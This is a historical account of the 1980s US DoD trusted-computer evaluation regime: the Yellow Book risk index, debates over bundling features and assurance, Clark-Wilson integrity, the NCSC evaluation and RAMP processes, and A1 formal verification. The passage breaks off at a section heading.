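The Orange Book did not specify which class a given site needed. The DoD Computer Security Center addressed that question in *Computer Security Requirements*, usually called the Yellow Book, which it issued in June 1985, before the center took the name NCSC. The booklet recommended a minimum class, partly because the department had no comprehensive policy on the subject.

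The center reduced the risk at a site to one number, the risk index, which measures the gap between the most sensitive data on the system and the least-cleared person who uses it:

risk index = R_max − R_min

Here R_max is the rating of the data and R_min is the rating of the user:

| Rating | Least-cleared user (R_min) | Most sensitive data (R_max) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No clearance | Unclassified |
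| 1 | No clearance, but authorized to see sensitive unclassified data | Sensitive unclassified |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential |
| 3 | Secret | Secret |
| 4 | Top Secret, after a background investigation | Secret with one category |
| 5 | Top Secret, after a special background investigation | Top Secret, or Secret with two or more categories |
| 6 | Authorized for one category | Top Secret with one category |
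| 7 | Authorized for several categories | Top Secret with two or more categories |

Categories count only if some users lack access to them. They also raise the ratings of sensitive unclassified and Confidential data by one point. Without categories, Secret data is rated 3 and Top Secret data is rated 5. The center justified this gap by citing the official definitions, under which losing Secret data causes "serious" damage to national security and losing Top Secret data causes "exceptionally grave" damage.

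If the user's rating is at least as high as the data's, the index is 0, or 1 if some users lack authorization for a category on the system. The center made an exception for Top Secret data and a user with a Top Secret clearance after an ordinary background investigation. The data has a rating of 5 and the user a rating of 4, so subtraction gives 1, but the center set the index to 0 because the user is cleared for the data.

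The class also depended on whether hostile code could get into the applications, meaning all the software outside the part that enforces security. An environment was "closed" if the people who wrote and maintained the applications had sufficient clearances and controls on changes kept malicious code out before and during use. For Secret or Top Secret data, a Secret clearance was sufficient. All other environments, which were the majority, were "open".

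| Risk index | Minimum class, open environment | Minimum class, closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2 | C2 |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 | Beyond current technology | Disputed (see below) |
| 6 or 7 | Beyond current technology | Beyond current technology |

There were a few exceptions. At index 0, C1 was enough if the system held no sensitive data, and no minimum class applied if every user was entitled to see everything on the system. At index 1, a site needed B2 if the system held classified data and some users lacked even a Confidential clearance, or if it held more than two types of compartmented information.

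The DoD Computer Security Center gave its reasons in a companion volume, *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985). It assumed that applications in an open environment contained malicious code, which could break through the TCB's controls or use a covert channel. In a closed environment, the main danger was that somebody would exploit an innocent error in an application. A B2 system's well-defined interface between applications and the TCB greatly reduced that danger, so the center accepted B2 there at index 3. At index 1, it still required B1 rather than C2 in a closed environment, because a system with users of different clearances needed mandatory controls.

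### A worked case: Top Secret data and Secret clearances

Suppose that a system in an open environment holds Top Secret data, with no categories, and that its least-cleared users have Secret clearances. This was roughly the position of the Air Force Data Services Center in the 1970s. The data has a rating of 5 and the users have a rating of 3:

risk index = 5 − 3 = 2

A risk index of 2 requires at least class B2, whether the environment is open or closed. The companion volume has tables for every combination of clearance and data, which confirm the index and the class.

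The result depends on the extra point for Top Secret. If the center had rated Top Secret data at 4, the index would have been 1 and a B1 system would have been enough. The site would then have assumed that its applications contained Trojan horses while relying on a system whose developer did not have to look for covert channels.

Small changes to the case can raise the required class. If the Top Secret data includes one category that some users are not authorized to see, the index rises to 3, which requires B3 in an open environment and B2 in a closed one. With two such categories, the index is 4, which requires A1 in an open environment and B3 in a closed one.

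With uncleared users, the index is 5. No class was sufficient for that in an open environment, so the site had to rely on other measures, such as guards, clearances or separate sessions for different levels of data. The DoD Computer Security Center's guidance and its companion volume, issued on the same day, disagree about closed environments. The table in the guidance puts index 5 beyond the technology of the time, but the companion volume allows an A1 system. A misprint may be the cause. The companion volume's text supports A1, since it describes uncleared users and Top Secret data as a case that only a closed environment makes possible.

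The index did not account for how critical the system's mission was, how severe the threat was or how much harm an interruption would do, because the center wanted a measure that every site could apply in the same way. The center advised considering a higher class if a system held a great deal of data at the top level or had many users with the lowest clearance, both of which were common in networks.

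Sites could also easily miscount their users, because the DoD Computer Security Center included people who never touched the machine but received output that nobody had reliably checked. Suppose a system holds Secret data and all its direct users have at least a Confidential clearance. The index is 3 − 2 = 1, and B1 is enough. If the site sends unclassified reports from the system to people without clearances, and nobody checks the reports first, those people become indirect users with a rating of 0 and the index rises to 3. In an open environment, the site would then need either a B3 system or somebody to check each report before it went out.

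## One scale for features and assurance, and the case against it

The Department of Defense wrote separate requirements for features and for assurance, but each product received a single rating for both. To earn a rating, a product had to meet every requirement of that class, so a manufacturer could not make up for weak assurance with extra features, or the reverse.

As a result, some reasonable requests had no rating. Suppose a bank wants file permissions and an audit trail, with strong evidence that nobody can get around them, but has no use for labels. The highest class without labels is C2, where testers look only for obvious flaws. To get a product whose developer has stripped the trusted computing base (TCB) to a minimum and argued for its correctness, the bank has to go up to B3 and accept the mandatory controls too. In *Musings on a Book of Orange*, Faigin (2013) counted this "bundling"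 as a failure, arguing that high assurance doesn't need multilevel security even though multilevel security needs high assurance.

### Claybrook's menu and Schell's ordered list

In the spring of 1982, while the criteria were still in their first draft, the drafters argued over an alternative in a Mitre report by Anne-Marie Claybrook. As Schaefer describes it, she proposed that developers choose from sets of policy, mechanism and assurance requirements according to what an application needed. The center would then evaluate each product against its developer's selection.

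Her supporters gave the example of a multilevel system that only processes transactions, at a site that allows no remote use. People at its terminals can't write programs, so they have fewer ways to attack it than users of a general time-sharing system have. Her supporters asked why such a system should have to meet every requirement of Nibaldi's level 4. Critics of the ordered levels also pointed out that Lee's panel, whose work Nibaldi had developed, never called for a strict hierarchy.

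Schell defended the hierarchy by drawing on his experience with defense procurement. He argued that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but aren't trained to judge which of several technical designs best suits an application. They needed a short, strictly ordered list keyed to the conditions in which a system would operate. For a system with remote users and data ranging from Confidential to Top Secret, an officer could look up the minimum class and then find the products that met it on the Evaluated Products List. Schaefer says that Schell's eloquence settled the dispute.

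Separate grades for features and assurance would leave many pairs of ratings with neither clearly better, which supports Schell. Suppose each were graded from 1 to 5, giving 25 possible ratings and 300 pairs of different ratings. In 100 of those pairs, one rating is higher for features and the other for assurance. The buyer then has to decide which matters more, and Schell wanted to spare procurement officers that decision. Claybrook's menu would have given them many more than two columns to weigh.

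But the single scale didn't work as Schell had hoped once procurement officers started using it. Schaefer reports that when the Air Force tried to specify a B2 system, the procurement officer refused. Multics was then the only B2 product on the list, and no other could qualify in time, so the officer considered the requirement anticompetitive.

Other customers asked for too much. Many contracts specified an A1 product for systems whose users were cleared for almost everything on the machine, where B1 would have been enough. To keep the system from becoming obsolete, at least one demanded A2, a class that had been dropped from the criteria. The center's staff ended up recommending lower classes to people who wanted the best available. Buyers could read the scale easily, as Schell had expected, but many took it for a measure of quality and didn't ask which class their site needed.

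### Why exclusion lists appeared at B3

The authors also had to put every feature in some class, whether or not it belonged with the other requirements there. One such feature was the list of excluded users and groups, which was new at B3. Schaefer says that Dan Edwards chose the class by elimination:

- C2 already added the audit trail, which the authors thought was hard enough.
- B1 was the entry to its division, so it was supposed to add labels and little else.
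- B2 already had covert channels, resistance to penetration and control over every subject and object.
- A1 was supposed to add only formal specification and analysis.

The remaining choices were to require exclusion lists at B3 or not at all. Nobody claimed that the lists depended on B3's minimal TCB or that sites with lower-rated systems had less use for them. Schaefer admits that because the authors deliberately spaced out the difficult requirements, the placement sometimes looked random. He later concluded that they should have left exclusion lists out or first published a model of how the lists of permitted and excluded users interact.

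The placement also encouraged readers to expect too much of the feature. Suppose Smith and Jones both have Secret clearances, and the owner of Secret file A puts Jones on its exclusion list. Smith, who may read A, runs a program containing a Trojan horse. The program copies A into Secret file B, which Jones may read. The exclusion list doesn't stop Jones from getting the information, and neither do the Bell–LaPadula rules, because both files are at the same level.

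Better testing or a formal proof would not remove this problem, because it isn't a programming error. Schaefer calls it an intrinsic property of information flow within a level. An A1 system resists many attacks that would defeat a C2 system, but its extra assurance does not help confine information among users at the same level. Schaefer was shocked to learn that some evaluators nevertheless gave the wording of the criteria priority over the mathematics.

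### Two virtual-machine monitors that would have failed

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a product with strong assurance could still receive a D, as KVM would have. According to Schaefer, KVM and another virtual-machine monitor, which he doesn't name, met all of A1's requirements for architecture and formal verification. Both would have failed for the same reason.

Suppose ten officers share a virtual machine at the Secret level, while others use a separate one at Top Secret. The kernel keeps the two machines apart, so a program in the Top Secret machine can't send a file to the Secret one. But the kernel treats the Secret machine as a single unit. The operating system inside that machine can identify which of the ten officers opened a file, but it is outside the TCB, so the evaluators couldn't count its controls. The monitor therefore failed the C1 requirement for individual access control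 and the C2 requirement for individual accountability. Because it failed at C1, it couldn't get credit for any requirements it met at the higher classes.

The evaluators wanted to solve the problem by limiting each virtual machine to one user. The kernel could then have treated the machine and its user as the same subject, but the ten officers could no longer have shared an operating system.

The low rating reflected a real weakness. If one of the ten officers had no need to know about another's work, only unevaluated software kept their files apart. A site that relied on an A1 rating to ensure that separation would have been misled.

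But D was misleading too. The site in the earlier example, with Top Secret data and Secret users, needed at least a B2 system. The main danger there is a leak between levels, which the kernel was built to prevent. The rating would have ruled out KVM and allowed a B2 product with weaker evidence for its design. It would also have put KVM below RACF, which had a C1. The detailed evaluation report could have explained this, but a buyer who started from the list of ratings would have had little reason to open it.

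### Clark and Wilson's case for integrity

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, raised a more basic objection in 1987. The military policy behind the Orange Book was mainly about keeping information secret. Businesses had secrets too, but they usually worried more about fraud and error. They needed data integrity, meaning that their records were correct and nobody could change them improperly.

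Accountants had worked on this problem long before computers, and Clark and Wilson built on two of their methods. In a well-formed transaction, a user can't change data arbitrarily but only in ways that keep it consistent, as when a bookkeeper matches every debit with a credit. Separation of duty divides an operation among several people, so that no one person can commit a fraud and conceal it. Clark and Wilson turned these into rules for a computer system, which in simplified form are:

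1. Checking programs confirm that the protected data is in a valid state, for example that the books balance.
2. Users can change protected data only through approved programs, and somebody has certified that each program takes valid data to another valid state.
3. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and somebody has certified that the list separates duties properly.
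4. The system confirms the identity of every user who runs one of these programs, and the program records enough in a permanent log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.
5. A program that accepts unchecked input, such as figures typed by a clerk, must either convert it to valid data or reject it.
6. Only a person with authority to certify a program can change the lists that govern it, and that person can't also run it.

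The reasoning resembles the Basic Security Theorem. If the data starts in a valid state and every program preserves validity, the data stays valid. But the Bell–LaPadula rules compare labels, so a computer can apply them without examining a file's contents. Whether a change to a ledger is valid depends on the business, so a person has to certify the program that makes the change.

Suppose a company orders $5,000 of parts. A buyer enters the order, a warehouse clerk records the delivery, and a third employee enters the supplier's invoice. A fourth runs the payment program, which checks that the three records agree. The program then subtracts $5,000 from both the company's cash and its debt to the supplier. The fourth employee can't open the ledger in a text editor and invent a debt, because the list allows that person to change the ledger only through the payment program. A dishonest buyer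 would need the warehouse clerk's help to get paid for parts that never arrived.

The Orange Book's access rules don't provide this protection. All four employees might be cleared for the same information, so the mandatory rules wouldn't distinguish between them. Discretionary control could let only the fourth employee write to the ledger, but that permission would normally apply to any program the employee ran, including the text editor. Clark and Wilson's list links the user and the data to a specific program, which an ordinary file permission doesn't do.

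The criteria did address one kind of improper change. Chokhani (1992) described their focus as protecting information from disclosure and system resources from modification. A user therefore couldn't tamper with the TCB's code, but a correct TCB might still let an authorized clerk falsify the accounts.

### No credit for going further

Adding Clark and Wilson's controls to a product would not change its rating. The National Research Council noted in 1991 that a system designed for the Clark-Wilson model might not qualify for any class. If it did qualify, it would get no special recognition for its integrity controls.

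The Council also cited LOCK, a government-funded project that aimed to exceed A1 in both features and assurance. The criteria had no rating above A1, so LOCK couldn't get a higher one, and buyers couldn't use the criteria to ask for what LOCK added. The Council thought a company without government money might never have developed such a system.

Reviewers of the first draft had raised this problem in 1982, when they asked whether a product should get extra credit for exceeding its class. Some of the authors objected that manufacturers would add features without the assurance to support them, then advertise the credit. Schaefer reports only that the majority prevailed, without saying which side that was. In any case, the National Research Council found that the process offered no incentive or reward for capabilities beyond the specific requirements.

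The NCSC responded quickly to Clark and Wilson's paper, helping to sponsor a three-day workshop on it in October 1987. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* described the result as a foundation for defining a model of integrity. More than three years later, the center still regarded integrity as a research topic. It told the National Research Council that adding integrity requirements would be premature because there were no formal models for the policies.

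The National Research Council rightly answered that the Orange Book didn't require a formal model below B2, and that most of the rated systems in commercial use were below that class. The center could therefore have added integrity requirements at C2 or B1 without waiting for the research. Its objection was reasonable only for the higher classes, where the evidence depended on a formal model.

### The case for fixed classes

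The National Research Council also recognized practical advantages in bundling. Evaluators who see many products aimed at the same class learn what to look for, while a menu may give them a new combination every time. Fixed classes concentrate demand. If every buyer asks for something different, no manufacturer can spread the cost of development and evaluation over enough sales. A fixed class can also prevent a foolish choice, such as elaborate access controls with no audit trail.

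Even so, the Council recommended a "somewhat unbundled" set of criteria, with guidelines to keep inexperienced buyers from choosing incompatible requirements. It believed bundling misled those buyers into thinking they could solve a complex security problem by choosing a product with the right rating. The contracts that demanded A1 for no good reason support that view.

European governments, and later the Common Criteria, separated features from assurance. Faigin, writing three decades after the Orange Book, thought the resulting flexibility had benefits but lost some of the forethought behind the original classes. People who knew the old criteria assumed that the Common Criteria still required protection for passwords and other login data, but the requirement was no longer explicit. He also saw a return to standard packages of requirements.

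Schaefer still defended the seven all-or-nothing classes about two decades after helping to write them. He granted that when developers or buyers write their own requirements, they settle what those requirements mean before the evaluation starts. This could have avoided some of the disputes that delayed Orange Book evaluations. But he expected this approach to produce a huge number of slightly different policies and kinds of assurance, which even sophisticated buyers would struggle to compare.

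Schaefer's main regret was that the authors hadn't said which requirements mattered most, because they thought it was obvious that some mattered more than others. For example, they cared more about reliably tracing individuals under mandatory control than about tracing them under discretionary control. Schaefer believes that stating these priorities would have avoided many bitter arguments and might have led to more A1 products.

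Ranking the requirements by importance might well have helped KVM, which failed on individual access control and accountability. But it would have changed the result only if evaluators could excuse a product from a less important requirement. They would then have needed rules for which requirements to excuse and how to show the omission in the rating, and the classes would no longer have been all-or-nothing.

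## How a product was evaluated, rated and kept on the list

A manufacturer that wanted a C2 rating for its operating system in 1988 first had to convince the National Security Agency (NSA) that the product was worth evaluating. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), a guide for manufacturers, described the steps. The company declared any foreign interests in its ownership, then sent four copies of a proposal covering its finances and staff, the product's design and target class, the number of systems already in use, and the government and commercial customers likely to need the product.

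The center didn't charge for evaluations, so the supply of evaluators limited how many products it could accept. It considered the company's abilities, the product's value to the government and whether the center had staff to spare. By the late 1990s it was also checking companies' credit ratings. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures* (2023), a copy of rules from about 1998, limited the program to companies incorporated in the United States and favored products with a good market share, giving the example of a database product with 35 percent of the American installed base. A less popular product could qualify if, for instance, a defense or intelligence agency needed it or it filled a gap in the Evaluated Products List (EPL).

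If the NSA accepted the proposal, it signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The company promised to give the center whatever it needed to evaluate the product, and the NSA promised to provide technical guidance and protect trade secrets. The company had to pay for its own share of the work, including documents, tests, staff and any changes to the product.

### Studying the design

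The evaluation team began with the design and made little or no use of the machine. The manufacturer supplied its user and administrator manuals, its hardware and software specifications, and the internal manuals its programmers used to find faults. The National Computer Security Center expected a new team that barely knew the product to be able to reach the right conclusion from this evidence alone.

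*Trusted Product Evaluation Questionnaire* (Elliot and Baker, 1992) helped the team find information in the documents. Its questions were sorted by class, so the manufacturer of a C2 candidate answered those for C1 and C2. For example, the manufacturer had to list every object that the product's file permissions didn't protect and explain why. It also had to state whether the system detected conflicts between a user's permissions and those of the user's group, and how the system resolved them. The Orange Book didn't specify how to resolve such conflicts in the exclusion lists at B3, but the questionnaire at least made manufacturers disclose how their products did it. For a B3 candidate, the manufacturer had to identify any code in the trusted computing base (TCB) that wasn't critical to protection and justify keeping it there.

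The team then wrote an Initial Product Assessment Report with a candidate rating, the highest class for which there was some evidence that the product met every requirement. A Technical Review Board checked that the team had applied the criteria consistently and that the product was ready for the next phase. Only the center and the manufacturer saw the report, because the analysis was incomplete and might reveal trade secrets.

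In 1988 the center was willing to help a manufacturer during this phase with a product still in development. About ten years later it wanted the product and the evidence to be complete before an evaluation began. Under the later rules, a first technical assessment could lead to rejection, a period of advice from the NSA or paid consultants, or an intensive preliminary review by a larger team. After a period of advice, the NSA reassessed the product's market potential as well as its technical progress. The manufacturer had to be ready to start within a month of signing the evaluation agreement. These rules kept evaluators from having to wait for unfinished work, but they made manufacturers spend more before they knew whether the center would evaluate the product.

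### Testing and the rating

For the formal evaluation, the manufacturer had to have a finished, marketable design and stop developing the release under evaluation. The center announced the evaluation and the candidate rating in a public bulletin. By the late 1990s, the manufacturer also trained the team in the system's internals, much as it would train its own developers, and provided a site for the tests.

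The functional tests required of the manufacturer depended on the product's class. For classes C1 to B1, the center usually accepted tests of each security mechanism, such as file permissions or auditing. The testers tried cases on both sides of the point at which a rule began to apply. For example, if a file's owner had let Smith read the file but not change it, they checked that Smith could read it but not write to it.

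At class B2 and above, the tests had to cover every TCB function that a user's program could call. The specifications for these classes listed all the functions, so a team could check that the manufacturer had tested each one. Lower-rated systems often had no such list, and the center considered it impractical to test every interface on them. If the team thought external tests were too weak, it could ask for tests of the code's internal workings. But the buyer of a C2 product still had less reason to think that the tests had covered every interface to the TCB.

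The 1985 standard set time limits for testing, but the 1988 guide set none for the proposal, the design phase or the evaluation as a whole. A manufacturer could therefore estimate how long the tests would take, but not when it would receive a rating.

After the tests, the team presented its results to the Technical Review Board. The board gave a recommendation, and NSA management made the final decision. The center then published a Final Evaluation Report and added the product to the EPL. The report could take a while to appear. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Information Systems Multics MR11.0* (1986), for example, has a report number from 1985 but is dated June 1986. Although the center's guide described final reports as public documents, this one took almost thirty years to reach the general public because the NSA had restricted it to the government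 and its contractors.

The National Computer Security Center attached warnings to an EPL entry. The rating applied only to the listed hardware and software. Testing could not guarantee that the product had no flaws, and the rating was not a general government endorsement. The manufacturer alone remained responsible for keeping the security mechanisms sound. If somebody later reported a vulnerability, the center could change the rating.

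The final report might also mention strengths that didn't affect the product's class. The National Computer Security Center's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, from about 1996, explained that many products received "extra credit" in the results for features required only at a higher class. A C2 product with such features was still rated C2, but buyers could learn about them from the report.

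Products that added one or more security functions to somebody else's system went through a shorter evaluation. These "subsystems" might check passwords, keep audit records or clear reused storage. The center skipped the design phase, tested whether the product performed as advertised and looked for obvious flaws. Under the 1988 rules, it then published an assessment but did not assign the product a class.

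### Who the evaluators were

The teams combined government employees with staff from nonprofit research contractors such as Mitre and the Aerospace Corporation. Many members were recent computer science graduates. Schaefer recalls that manufacturers complained about evaluators who had less experience than the developers they were judging, calling these evaluators "Ivory Tower" and "wet behind the ears".

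The center had trouble hiring experienced evaluators. Few Americans had spent years working on computer security, and many of those who had wanted to build a product rather than "look over someone else's shoulder". The center therefore set up an intensive training program, but a course couldn't replace experience of breaking into systems. Schaefer thought people with that experience better understood why certain ways of structuring a system mattered.

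The center had also hoped its teams would suggest creative solutions to design problems. This rarely happened, partly because manufacturers had little confidence in the advice. Giving advice also raised a legal difficulty, because a government employee who recommended a particular change might appear to be directing a contractor, and the manufacturers weren't contractors. A manufacturer might therefore learn that its design was unacceptable but not what would be acceptable.

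When manufacturers complained to the center's senior staff, evaluators resented any intervention from people who didn't know the details of the case. Schaefer still intervened at least twice, in an A1 evaluation and a B2 evaluation, and pressed management to break a stalemate. At those levels, evaluators had less guidance on when they had checked enough, and manufacturers needed either sales or a reason to disband their development teams.

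### Rulings that worked like case law

The Orange Book used a vocabulary its writers had come to share over years of working together, but the evaluators had to apply the words as written. Class C2 required discretionary control over "named objects", such as files and programs. Lipner reports that evaluators and manufacturers soon disagreed about what else the phrase covered.

Suppose that two programs on a C2 system exchange messages through a channel that the operating system provides. If the channel is a named object, the system has to let somebody choose which users may use it and be able to record when they do. Otherwise, the manufacturer can leave the channel as it is. Whether the channel counts as a named object may determine how the manufacturer writes a central part of the system, and a wrong guess can be very expensive to correct later.

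At first, the evaluators asked the authors. Schaefer says the authors often gave different answers, although none of them had noticed an ambiguity while writing. Dan Edwards and Mario Tinto, who managed the evaluation work, had already decided that teams should document their technical decisions in detail. These decisions would work like case law, so that a later team facing the same question would give the same answer.

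The center eventually developed a formal procedure for these rulings, which it called interpretations. According to the National Computer Security Center, a group of experienced evaluators drafted each one and posted it on Dockmaster, the center's Multics system, where manufacturers could comment. The group revised the draft, sometimes several times, before the program accepted and announced it. The program also kept an edition of the criteria annotated with all current interpretations.

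According to Schaefer, an interpretation took weeks, months or even years. Until it was final, the ruling might contradict any advice a team gave the manufacturer. Some evaluations stalled for so long that the hardware became obsolete and the manufacturer cancelled the product. The evaluations of Multics and the Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) found technical problems, which Honeywell corrected, but both also lost a lot of time to arguments over wording.

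Interpretations also tended to add requirements, which people in the program called "criteria creep". A ruling that message channels counted as named objects, for example, would give manufacturers more to control and audit even though the Orange Book's text hadn't changed. The new requirements applied to evaluations already under way, so a manufacturer could fall further behind while it waited. Manufacturers had faced a similar problem before August 1983, while the center was evaluating products against successive drafts. They at first insisted that their contracts name the draft, but later realized that a rating under anything but the final text would look like a failure to meet the real requirements.

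The center had good reason to make its rulings binding. Otherwise, two teams could have given different ratings to products with the same weakness, and buyers would have had no way to know. Applying new rulings only to products that entered evaluation later would have softened their effect, but two C2 products might then have met different requirements, which would have weakened the single scale that Schell had defended.

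### Arguments on Dockmaster

The center opened a "Criteria Discussion" forum on Dockmaster in 1985, and evaluators and manufacturers posted more than 2,500 entries over the next fifteen years. Lipner found that most entries were technical. Some contributors asked whether a C2 or B1 system could leave any objects outside its access controls. Others asked how far login and auditing should apply to operators in the machine room, who could take a tape or a printout anyway.

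He also found an adversarial tone in some exchanges from the mid and late 1980s. One entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". A manufacturer couldn't design a product to meet that definition, because it depended on what the evaluators would decide later.

The two sides also argued about design documents. For C2, the Orange Book required little beyond the "philosophy of protection". By the mid-1980s, evaluators were asking for much more, saying they couldn't otherwise understand a system well enough to judge it. Even for C1, the center's 1988 guide called for the sort of information a new developer would need to support the system.

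Manufacturers thought this was excessive for ordinary commercial security. Their documents were often incomplete or out of date, so they added staff or hired contractors to write new ones. Lipner says these documents were written to satisfy the evaluators rather than to guide the developers.

The evaluators were right that nobody can assess a system without understanding it. A description written afterwards could help them with that, but it couldn't show that the developers had worked from a careful design. The center later reduced the uncertainty by publishing rules on the form and content of documents for C2 and B1. These called for four main documents:

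- An architecture summary divided the product into logical parts and pointed to the detailed design documents for each.
- An interface summary listed every interface that mattered to security.
- An extended philosophy of protection explained how the product met the criteria, requirement by requirement.
- A test matrix showed which tests covered which parts of the product.

Manufacturers could reuse existing material, and they at least knew what the center wanted before the evaluation began.

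Unusual designs also caused trouble. A former employee of one manufacturer told Lipner about a distributed system whose TCB ran on its own microcomputer. The system controlled access with a mechanism similar to the tokens in Tymshare's Gnosis. The evaluators required the company to build a tool that reported who had access to what. They also required an isolated TCB on a computer used only for administration, even though no untrusted program or user could attack the TCB from that computer. The employee believed that evaluators "made up" an interpretation whenever a product didn't work as they expected.

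The first demand was reasonable, since an owner who can't find out who has access to a file can hardly control it. The second is harder to defend because it apparently protected the TCB from an attacker who couldn't exist in that design. This is only one manufacturer's account, but Schaefer, who was the center's chief scientist, agrees with the manufacturers that interpretations were slow, costly and tended to add requirements.

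### Why RACF received a C1

The first draft used IBM's RACF as its example of a C2 product, but RACF received a C1. According to Schaefer, no other product ever received that rating. He presented the certificate to IBM himself and remembers that he and the center's director were more embarrassed than IBM's representative.

Lipner attributes RACF's rating to its failure to clear reused storage, while Schaefer attributes it to the option to switch off auditing. According to Lipner, IBM's engineers thought clearing the storage would slow the system too much. ACF2, a competing add-on, did clear reused storage and received a C2 at about the same time.

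Schaefer was closer to the decision, but the text of the criteria fits Lipner's explanation better. C2 required a system to be *able* to record events and to let the administrator select what to audit, so an option to switch off the recording did not obviously break that rule. The requirement to clear reused storage was much clearer, and Lipner thinks IBM should have seen the problem by reading the Orange Book. Both explanations may be true, since failing either requirement was enough to deny RACF a C2.

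IBM later submitted RACF as part of a complete operating system. The *Final Evaluation Report IBM MVS/ESA* (1990) has a section on RACF and another on mandatory labels for printed pages, which the criteria required from B1 upwards.

### The Rainbow Series

Evaluators and manufacturers asked for guidance on topics ranging from choosing passwords to combining lists of permitted and excluded users, so Sheila Brand started the Rainbow Series. George Jelen had asked during the drafting how to tell which class a given site needed. Schell's answer became the risk index in the Yellow Book, one of the first booklets in the series.

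Evaluators had to apply the booklets containing the criteria and the official interpretations. Most of the others only gave advice, but some, including the National Computer Security Center's *Rating Maintenance Phase Program* (1989), set out procedures. The table lists the main volumes.

| Volume | Date | Purpose | Role in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | 1983, reissued 1985 | States the requirements for each class | Binding |
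| Yellow Book | 1985 | Helps a site choose a class | None; for buyers |
| Trusted Network Interpretation (Red Book) | 1987 | Applies the criteria to networks | Binding for networks |
| Trusted Product Evaluation (Bright Blue Book) | 1988 | Explains the process to manufacturers | Procedure |
| Rating Maintenance Phase Program | 1989, revised 1995 | Extends a rating to new releases | Procedure |
| Trusted Database Interpretation | 1991 | Applies the criteria to databases and similar applications | Binding for databases |
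| Trusted Product Evaluation Questionnaire | Version 2, 1992 | Collects information about a product | Information only |
| Guides to single topics, such as object reuse or configuration management | Various | Explain one requirement and ways to meet it | Advice |

The center sent single copies free to any address in the United States. Schaefer considers many of the volumes scholarly and still valuable, but he says the series became "something of a self-perpetuating institution", because wider use of the criteria kept raising questions that required new booklets. A manufacturer could follow a guide closely and still fail, because the evaluation team would judge the product by the wording of the requirements and interpretations.

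### Keeping a rating

A rating applied to an exact version, but manufacturers kept changing their products. By the time a long evaluation ended, the rated version might be several maintenance releases behind the one on sale. Buyers then had to choose between an old rated version and a new unrated one. Aging products affected the center too. By about 1996, it couldn't run its website on Dockmaster because the system's B2-rated version of Multics lacked the necessary network features.

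A full evaluation of every release would have taken too long, so the center created the Ratings Maintenance Program (RAMP), which gave much of the work to the manufacturer. A trained employee, the vendor security analyst, examined each change as developers made it. The analyst had to know computer security and the product well enough to tell whether the change weakened any protection.

Suppose that the manufacturer from the start of this section has its C2 rating and wants to make deleting files faster. In the rated version, the system clears a file's storage as soon as a user deletes the file. In the new version, it would do the clearing later, when the machine is less busy. The process would go roughly as follows:

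1. The analyst discusses the proposal with a technical contact at the NSA.
2. The analyst checks whether any program could get the storage before the system clears it, since that would break the object-reuse requirement.
3. If the change is safe, the developers make it and test it, and the manufacturer keeps the change order, the analysis and the test results as evidence.
4. When the release is ready, the manufacturer presents all the changes that affect security to the Technical Review Board.
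5. The board makes a recommendation to NSA management. If management approves, the rating carries over to the new release, the center adds an entry to the EPL, and the manufacturer updates the Final Evaluation Report.

The National Computer Security Center's *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document* (1995) provided for audits, so the center didn't have to rely entirely on the analyst's word. The center could also review a manufacturer's work between releases. Even so, RAMP gave up some independence to gain speed. The analyst worked for a company that wanted the rating, and the board mostly saw evidence that the company had collected.

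RAMP could preserve a rating but not raise it. A manufacturer that wanted to move from C2 to B1 needed a complete new evaluation.

The center at first limited the program to classes C1 to B1 and planned to extend it with experience. Schaefer says the staff still hadn't agreed on how to apply it at B2 and above when he left. One likely difficulty is that a small change could invalidate much more of the evidence at those levels. A new error message might need only a quick check in a C2 system, but in a B2 system it could open a covert channel, so someone would have to repeat part of the search for channels and update the specification.

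By about 1998, the National Computer Security Center required every manufacturer in the evaluation program to take part in RAMP. For C2 and B1 products, the manufacturer was fully responsible for analysing the changes. It therefore had to keep paying for an analyst and a growing file of evidence as long as it wanted its new releases rated.

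## The A1 systems and what was proved about them

A manufacturer with an A1 rating had the most evidence to keep up to date, including a proof that the formal specification of its design conformed to the formal policy model. Specialists wrote the proof using a verification tool, a program that checks the steps of a proof and can sometimes find them.

Suppose a designer wants to let a running program change its security level. The model requires that whenever a program *s* has a file *o* open for reading, level(*s*) ≥ level(*o*). The specification lets *s* move to any level up to its user's clearance. To prove this function is safe, a specialist assumes the requirement holds before the change and tries to show that it still holds afterwards.

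The attempt fails because a program at Secret may have a Secret file open, and if it moves down to Confidential it will be reading a file above its level. The designer has found this flaw before anybody has written the code, and can correct it by making the function first close every file above the new level.

The proof now succeeds, but the design may still leak. The program could have copied part of the Secret file into its own memory, and at its new level it can write that text to a Confidential file. If the specification treats the program's memory as a labeled object, the proof will fail again because of this leak. If the specification leaves memory out, the tool can't detect the leak, and somebody has to notice the omission by thinking about the real machine.

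The table shows the kind of evidence that supported each step at A1.

| Step | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the security policy to the formal model | Human judgement | The model omits something that matters |
| From the model to the specification | Proof with an approved tool, plus informal argument | The specification leaves out part of the machine |
| From the specification to the source code | Informal mapping and tests | A programmer makes a mistake |
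| From the source code to the running system | Tests | The compiler or the hardware has a fault |
| From the master copy to the customer | Trusted distribution | Somebody tampers with the master copy |

The specification also helped in the search for covert channels. Richard Feiertag of SRI International, a research institute in California, developed an influential tool that traced how information flowed between the variables in a specification. In the file-lock example, a Top Secret program changes the variable that records the lock, and an uncleared program learns its value when the system refuses a write. A tool of this kind can find that flow, but it can't find one that depends on something missing from the specification, such as the time a disk takes to respond.

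Discretionary control was harder to reason about than the label rules because users can pass permissions to each other. In 1976 Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible protection system, whether somebody could eventually obtain a given permission. Specialists could still prove properties of particular systems. But Schaefer recalls that this result, and the variety of discretionary rules customers wanted, strongly suggested that high-assurance systems couldn't depend on discretionary control alone.

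### The dispute over unproved code

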